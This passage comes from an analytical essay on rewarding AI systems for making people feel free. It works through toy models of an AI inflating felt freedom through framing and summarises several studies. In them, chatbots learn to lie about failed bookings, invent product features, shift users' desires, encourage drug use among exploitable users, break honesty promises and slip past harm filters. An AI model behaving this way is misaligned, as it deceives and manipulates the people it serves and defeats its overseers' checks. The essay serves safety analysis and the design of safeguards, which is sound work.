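Zhang and colleagues come closest to showing that people can feel freer while their values are less fulfilled. Their participants felt more in control with an agent that gave them fewer chances to intervene and sent some of their secrets without asking, so felt control rose as actual control fell. But the number of people who managed to remove a secret hardly differed, and some participants may have been glad to have fewer messages to check, so it isn't clear that their values suffered. The other studies either don't report felt freedom or have nothing to compare it with. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study described a sense of control that they might have had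 anyway. Sharma and colleagues found approval alongside false beliefs, and Salvi and colleagues found satisfaction alongside steering, but neither is felt freedom. The eleven people who sent letters in Yang's study did something they didn't want to do, which is a loss by their own standards, though one letter is little evidence about a whole life.

Researchers could test for the full pattern with fairly small changes to the bookshop experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) already describes an experiment that separately records whether people flag a manipulative message, go along with it, and report manipulation afterwards. Researchers could also ask how free the choice felt. They could ask readers beforehand what they want from a book, secretly remove the best matches from the catalogue for half of them, and give some readers in each half a chatbot that flatters their taste. A month later, they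 could ask who had read the book and whether it gave them what they had wanted. The full pattern would be present, at least for one purchase, if the readers with both the flattering chatbot and the poorer catalogue had felt freest and got the least out of their book.

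## Rewarding a system for making people feel free, and possible safeguards

None of the AI systems in these studies had the goal of increasing felt freedom. Under Glisic's proposal, an AI would have that goal, so it would have a reason to look for any way of raising the feeling, including ways that do nothing for people's values. Glisic's *Freedom Is All We Need* mentions persuasion, drugs, brain implants and manipulated votes as possible forms of "reward hacking", or scoring highly in a way the designers didn't intend. Whether an AI would use them depends largely on whether they raise the score more easily than real help does.

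### When inflation pays

Suppose that felt freedom, $F$, is the sum of a person's value fulfilment, $V$, and a framing effect, $B$, which comes from how the AI presents their situation to them:

$$F = V + B$$

The numbers in this example are invented. The person starts with a value fulfilment of 0.48 and no framing effect, and the AI has six units of effort to use. Each unit of real help raises value fulfilment by 0.02. Each unit of framing raises the feeling of freedom by 0.05 but lowers value fulfilment by 0.01, because the flattering picture hides options the person would have used.

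| How the AI spends its six units | Felt freedom | Value fulfilment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All on help | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All on framing | 0.72 | 0.42 |

An AI that maximises felt freedom will choose framing and leave the person worse off than before. It will do so whenever a unit of framing, after subtracting the harm, adds more to the feeling than a unit of help. Here that condition holds:

$$0.05 - 0.01 > 0.02$$

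The harm counts against framing only because it makes people feel less free, and in the model, people feel all of it. If they don't notice the options they are missing, the system gets even more reward for framing.

Framing becomes riskier if people can find out about it. Suppose discovery lowers felt freedom by 0.1 for each unit of framing, half because the framing stops working and half because people resent it. If the chance of discovery is $q$, a unit of framing adds $0.04 - 0.1q$ to felt freedom on average. A unit of help adds 0.02, so framing no longer adds more than help once the chance of discovery reaches 20%.

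A more skilful AI would accept a higher risk of discovery. If each unit of framing added 0.08 instead of 0.05, discovery would subtract 0.13 per unit, because the AI would lose more when the framing stopped working. Framing would still be worthwhile for the AI until the chance of discovery reached about 38%. The AI could also put some effort into avoiding discovery.

So far, every unit of help has been equally useful, but in practice the easiest problems often come first. Suppose the first unit of help adds 0.06, the second 0.05, and each later one 0.02. If nobody can discover the framing, the AI will help twice and then switch to framing. Value fulfilment will rise to 0.59 and then fall to 0.55, while felt freedom will climb steadily to 0.75. Someone who tested the AI only during the first two units would find that felt freedom matched value fulfilment perfectly.

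### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of the system's attempts at a task, a program learns to predict which attempt they prefer, and the system learns to do what the program scores highly.

In one example, an AI installs software for a user who sees only a log, and the AI can keep error messages out of that log. If the user takes a log without errors as a good sign, the AI gets a better rating for hiding a failure than for admitting it.

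Let $G$ be the true value of what happened, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that the rater estimates from what they saw. The overestimation error is $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and the underestimation error is $\max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a system can behave badly compared with some alternative:

- In *deceptive inflation*, the average overestimation error is larger and the average estimated value is higher.
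- In *overjustification*, the average underestimation error is smaller but the average true value is lower.

If felt freedom is treated as the estimate and value fulfilment as the true value, framing in the example is deceptive inflation compared with help, because it produces both more felt freedom (0.72 against 0.60) and a larger overestimate (0.30 against zero). Overjustification would be spending too much effort on making real benefits visible. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work she has done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

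They prove that if the top-rated behaviour isn't truly the best, and the truly best behaviour isn't top-rated, then the top-rated behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one. They assume that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The rater forms beliefs from this without knowing how the system generally behaves, and tends to prefer whatever seems better, more reliably when the difference is large. They also assume that training has unlimited comparisons to learn from, but treats the rater as having seen everything.

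The reason is quite simple. Write $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ for the average estimated and true values, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the average overestimation and underestimation errors. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

The top-rated behaviour has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best behaviour, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. Either its $E^+$ must then be larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ must be smaller, which is overjustification.

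Most of the assumptions help show that training on ratings leads a system to maximise how good things *look*. Glisic's AI would maximise how free people *feel* from the start, so the last step applies to it directly if the feeling and value fulfilment can be put on the same scale.

Making raters more suspicious helps only up to a point. In the software example, a user who strongly suspects hidden errors gives the AI no reason to hide them. But in a second example, a user who doubts that a short log means success teaches the AI to produce long logs that users don't want to read.

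Lang and colleagues also gave the training process information about what the rater believes on seeing each log, which led to the best behaviour in three of four test cases where ordinary training had failed. It didn't help in the fourth, because the ratings were compatible with several different sets of values. For some cases, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler correction of giving the program that learns from the ratings only what the rater saw, so that it can't attribute the rater's approval to things the rater never noticed.

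*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) found a similar gap between ratings and results when training a shopping chatbot on simulated customers. The customers couldn't see the products' features and had to ask. Liang and colleagues scored each conversation −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked what they needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise higher the closer the price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two models had 8K resolution, when none of the available models did.

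### Changing the person who gives the score

Lang and colleagues treat the rater's values as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a system can change those values.

In their example, an AI can leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the AI loses 100 points in the first round. But that round also turns him into a believer, and he then awards 100 points for every further round. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, converting him gives it a higher total than leaving him alone as long as there are at least three rounds.

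Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases in which a person can change only once, and irreversibly. If the AI can earn a higher average score from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then over a long enough period every optimal plan includes the change. In the earlier example, a person's score rose from 0.48 to 0.54 just because they came to care less about family and more about work. Even if persuading them caused a one-off loss of 0.3, an AI that collected a score each month would gain an extra 0.06 each time and recover the loss in five months.

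Making the AI plan only a short way ahead would remove this incentive, but it would create others. A website designed only to get the next click benefits from showing misleading headlines, whereas one designed for the longer term may avoid them because disappointed readers don't come back.

### Learning to manipulate from simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through, or to make the user doubt the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

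Both tricks remove the user's frustration without getting them a ticket. The lie changes what the user believes, while the remark about the weather can change what the user wants.

In another setting, the chatbot talked to people about their personal problems. When only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful wishes, it learned to recognise those users from how they described themselves. It encouraged them to do things like take drugs, and gave everyone else sensible advice. An average score across all users would hardly show such harm, and Glisic's total has the same weakness.

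The usual remedies didn't work well. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking, which the second model had more trouble recognising.

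All the users in the experiments were language models, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where bad behaviour could win approval. The chatbots were also small by today's standards. So the experiments show that this kind of training can produce bad behaviour, but not how often it would with real people. Approval is also different from felt freedom. But real users of Claude gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so the incentive exists outside simulations too.

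### Rules about honesty and effort

An AI could make Marta feel freer about missing her choir by convincing her that she could never have Thursdays free, or by making her stop caring about singing. A good safeguard would have to cover changes to both beliefs and desires.

Glisic's rule that the AI must answer questions truthfully is meant for extreme cases, such as an AI that secretly drugs people or puts them in a simulation where they feel free. People could ask whether this was happening, the AI would have to admit it, and the freedom score would drop.

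The rule protects against changed beliefs only if people ask the right question. If 30% of people ask the AI about their situation, and half of them ask something that exposes the framing, the chance of discovery is 15%, and the AI in the example still gains from framing. People are also least likely to ask about something that seems settled, such as whether Thursdays are really impossible. And true answers can mislead, as when a chatbot describes one book at length and the others briefly.

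Changed desires are an even harder problem. If Marta asks whether the AI made her lose interest in the choir, it can say yes, and she may not mind.

An AI may also break the rule when its score rewards something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of a language model that held different beliefs about what its grader rewarded. When a version from late in training believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke an explicit promise only 9% of the time. It did so much more often when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, even though the leadership demanded honesty. The difference was small for a version from earlier in training. Honesty would therefore probably have to be part of the score, which requires somebody who can recognise it.

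Glisic also requires that tricking people take more effort than helping them. In the post's example, making a great taco should be easier than making a mediocre one and persuading you that it is great.

In the model, this requirement means that a unit of effort spent on framing must add less to the feeling than a unit spent on help. It describes a measure that would be safe to maximise, but not how to build one. The requirement may well hold for tacos, because you can taste them. It would also have to hold for very hard problems, where persuasion has its greatest advantage, and keep holding as AI gets better at persuading. It covers only false beliefs, so an AI that taught you to love mediocre tacos would still satisfy it.

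### Asking again later

Another safeguard would be to tell people everything the AI had done to influence them, ask them again how free they feel, and count only the second answer. In the example, people would then be certain to discover the framing, and each unit of it would lower the score by 0.06. Lang and colleagues mention an ideal version of this, which they call unrealistic, where raters know exactly how a system behaves and reason perfectly about it. The raters' estimates would then be right on average, and the system would gain nothing by misleading them.

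An AI that deals with someone every day influences them in thousands of small ways, so the disclosure would have to be a summary, and the way it is framed can influence them too. Someone other than the AI should write it. Even then, people may trust the AI more than they should, as they do with some defaults even when they know about them.

A drop in felt freedom after disclosure is also hard to interpret. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering questions about them, so asking is itself an intervention. A long account of how an AI influenced Marta might make her feel manipulated even if the AI had only given her good advice. If the AI has changed her desires, she may still say she feels free after reading the account. This could mean that she learned something about herself or that the persuasion worked.

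Delayed ratings rely on events, rather than explanations, to correct people's beliefs. Liang and colleagues also trained their shopping chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave after seeing how their purchases turned out. Satisfaction and the quality of the purchases then rose together, and the chatbot truthfully told customers that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. This training also improved results and satisfaction in a study with real people.

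A language model simulated the outcomes, so the customers didn't have to wait for them. Liang and colleagues argue that these outcomes needn't be perfectly accurate, as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes.

Delaying the rating works well against false promises. If an AI falsely tells Marta that the hospital has approved her Thursdays off, she will find out by the end of the month. But if it falsely tells her that free Thursdays are impossible, she will keep working on Thursdays, as she would if the claim were true, and nothing that happens will contradict it. A delayed rating would catch this lie only if someone also showed her what could have happened.

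Delaying the rating can make things worse when an AI can change what people want. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The AI learns that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied in the long run than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly content. A rating at the end counts only her final view, so it doesn't penalize the AI for changing or overriding her earlier wishes if she approves afterwards.

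### Judging by earlier or better-considered values

An AI could instead keep using the values people had at the start. Talking Marta out of singing would then no longer raise her score, because the AI would still count singing as heavily as before.

Judging the AI by a person's initial values stops it from gaining directly by changing those values, but it also prevents the person from outgrowing them. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. A therapy chatbot that serves his initial values would encourage this thinking, even if he would have come to question it on his own. Similarly, if Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, the AI would have a reason to keep him one.

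Judging an AI by people's starting values doesn't guarantee that it will leave their desires alone. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he knows it may not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he comes to hate the life. By his original values, the AI should keep him working as a poet. Using starting values doesn't prevent false beliefs either, since Marta can value singing as much as ever and still believe that Thursdays are impossible.

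A more attractive standard is what people would want after careful reflection with good information. This should deal with both false beliefs and unwelcome changes in desire. But somebody has to decide which conditions of reflection count, and people's considered judgements can adapt to their circumstances, just as their desires do. Carroll and colleagues add that even when an AI aims for the right values, pursuing them may change the person into someone who no longer holds them, as happened with Derek.

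Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either encourages some undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious standard lets the AI act only if everyone the person could become would find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Repairing Marta's faulty scheduling app would probably pass, because almost any version of her would like a working one. Advising her whether to leave nursing might not, because the Marta who stays and the Marta who leaves could judge the result differently. In many of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only choice that passes.

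### Byrnes's argument that good and bad influence are hard to separate

Kanwal and Tran propose judging how people's preferences develop over time, instead of choosing one set to satisfy. They want people to endorse the changes on reflection, stay aware of the facts and remain protected from manipulation. This would require a way to tell manipulation from helpful influence.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that there is a principled way to do this. He thinks that people draw the line by picturing the will as uncaused. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. But people's wishes have causes, such as their biology and surroundings. The better an AI understands these causes, the less use it will have for a distinction that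 ignores them.

People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes therefore worries that an AI with both a strong goal and a rule against manipulation might gradually shift people's norms towards its goal and count every step as helpful advice.

He considers several safeguards. An AI that must never change what people want could hardly tell them anything, since even plain facts can change a person's aims. An AI that doesn't care what people end up believing would be a poor teacher, because explaining something difficult requires noticing where the other person is confused. Asking people to judge the influence afterwards fails in the worst case, because a brainwashed person would approve of it.

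Max Harms, who had suggested the first of these rules as a stopgap, replied that it should protect people's basic values, not their plans. An AI may tell you that the shop is closed, even though this changes where you go. But it shouldn't tell you harrowing stories about pigs to change how much you care about them. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he doesn't know how to build this distinction into the kind of AI he works on. The rule also has a drawback, since someone who learns how pigs live may be glad to care more.

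Another commenter thinks human judgement can tell manipulation from acceptable influence well enough. People could tell the AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases so that they can veto them. A critic answered that an AI with other aims could steer people away from asking the questions that would lead to a veto.

Other replies offer tests, such as whether we would trust a change in advance. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would want more of it afterwards, because they don't regard that change in their desires as legitimate. Byrnes finds the word "legitimate" helpful here, but not a precise definition.

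A second test uses the opinions of all the people someone might become, depending on what the AI does. The Marta who lost interest in the choir may approve of how the AI persuaded her, but the versions of her that it left alone may be appalled. Somebody still has to decide which versions to include and how much weight to give each.

The most practical test is whether people with different values end up wanting different things after an AI advises them, as they often should if the advice is good. If they all end up wanting what is cheapest to provide, the AI has probably been steering them. The test isn't conclusive, because people also come to agree when they learn the same facts, but researchers could run it without first defining manipulation.

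Byrnes's argument leaves some cases clear. Lying to Marta about Thursdays, for example, is manipulation on almost any view. But an AI under pressure to raise a score will tend to move from clear manipulation to unclear cases, as the booking chatbot did when the second model stopped it from lying.

### Adding a measure of options

The remaining safeguards don't require anyone to decide which desires are truly a person's own. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how many different goals a person could reach, whatever they currently want. One version of the measure is

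$$W = \log_2 \sum_g p_g^2$$

where $p_g$ is the probability that the person would succeed if they pursued goal $g$. Someone who can choose freely among eight outcomes and be sure of getting any of them has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, but a choice between two coin tosses with four different possible outcomes is worth $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

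The AI doesn't try to guess what people actually want, so it can't raise $W$ just by persuading Marta to give up singing. The probabilities also depend on what people know, so telling her about an unused clause in her contract would raise $W$, while convincing her that free Thursdays are impossible would lower it.

Unlike Glisic's sum, Heitzig and Potham's way of combining people's scores also protects those with few options. They add up $-2^{-W}$ over each person's score $W$. Taking away someone's last choice between two certain outcomes lowers their $W$ from 1 to 0 and the total by 0.5. Giving more options to another person who already has at least one bit can't make up for this.

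However, the measure treats all goals as equally important. If Marta has eight certain options and loses the choir but gains two evening classes that don't interest her, $W$ rises from 3 to about 3.17 bits. Felt freedom could correct this, because she would notice the loss and feel less free. The two measures should therefore work better together, provided that the AI has to keep both from falling. If it only had to keep their average from falling, a gain in one could offset a loss in the other.

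This would rule out the kind of framing in the example, which hides options, but not flattery that hides nothing. Such flattery would still add 0.05 to the feeling for each unit of effort, compared with 0.02 for help.

It also would not stop an AI that changed Marta's desires first. Once she no longer cared about the choir, the AI could replace it with the two classes. She would have more options and feel no less free. To prevent this, someone would have to put the choir, or close friendships and music in general, on a list of things the AI may not take away. Glisic hoped to avoid making such a list of values.

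The measure also depends on the AI's model of the world and of how people make decisions. Heitzig and Potham have so far explored it only in simple situations. They recommend that the AI choose higher-scoring actions more often, but not always choose the highest-scoring one, so that errors in the measure do less damage.

### Using felt freedom only as a check

Designers could also leave felt freedom out of the AI's objective and have other people regularly ask users how free they feel. The AI would then gain nothing by inflating their answers. The check would still miss changes that people don't notice or no longer mind. For example, an AI whose goal was to fill shifts cheaply might still have reason to persuade nurses that Thursdays are impossible.

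A check can also become a target without anyone intending it. Even if a company never rewards an AI for making people feel free, it can select for this by keeping only the versions that pass the check. Suppose 10% of the versions it develops inflate felt freedom, and 90% of these pass, compared with 60% of the others. The inflating versions then make up 14% of those the company keeps. If it builds new versions in the same proportions as those it kept and tests them again, the share rises to 20%, and after a third round it is 27%.

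Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful behaviour out of the training data. The chatbot learned behaviour that the filter couldn't catch.

How people respond to a low rating of felt freedom therefore matters as much as who collects it. If nurses say they feel less free under a new scheduling system, the hospital should find out which evenings they have lost and whether they could get them back. A hospital that just keeps changing the software until the ratings recover may end up with the system that is best at making nurses feel free, even though they still have to work those evenings.
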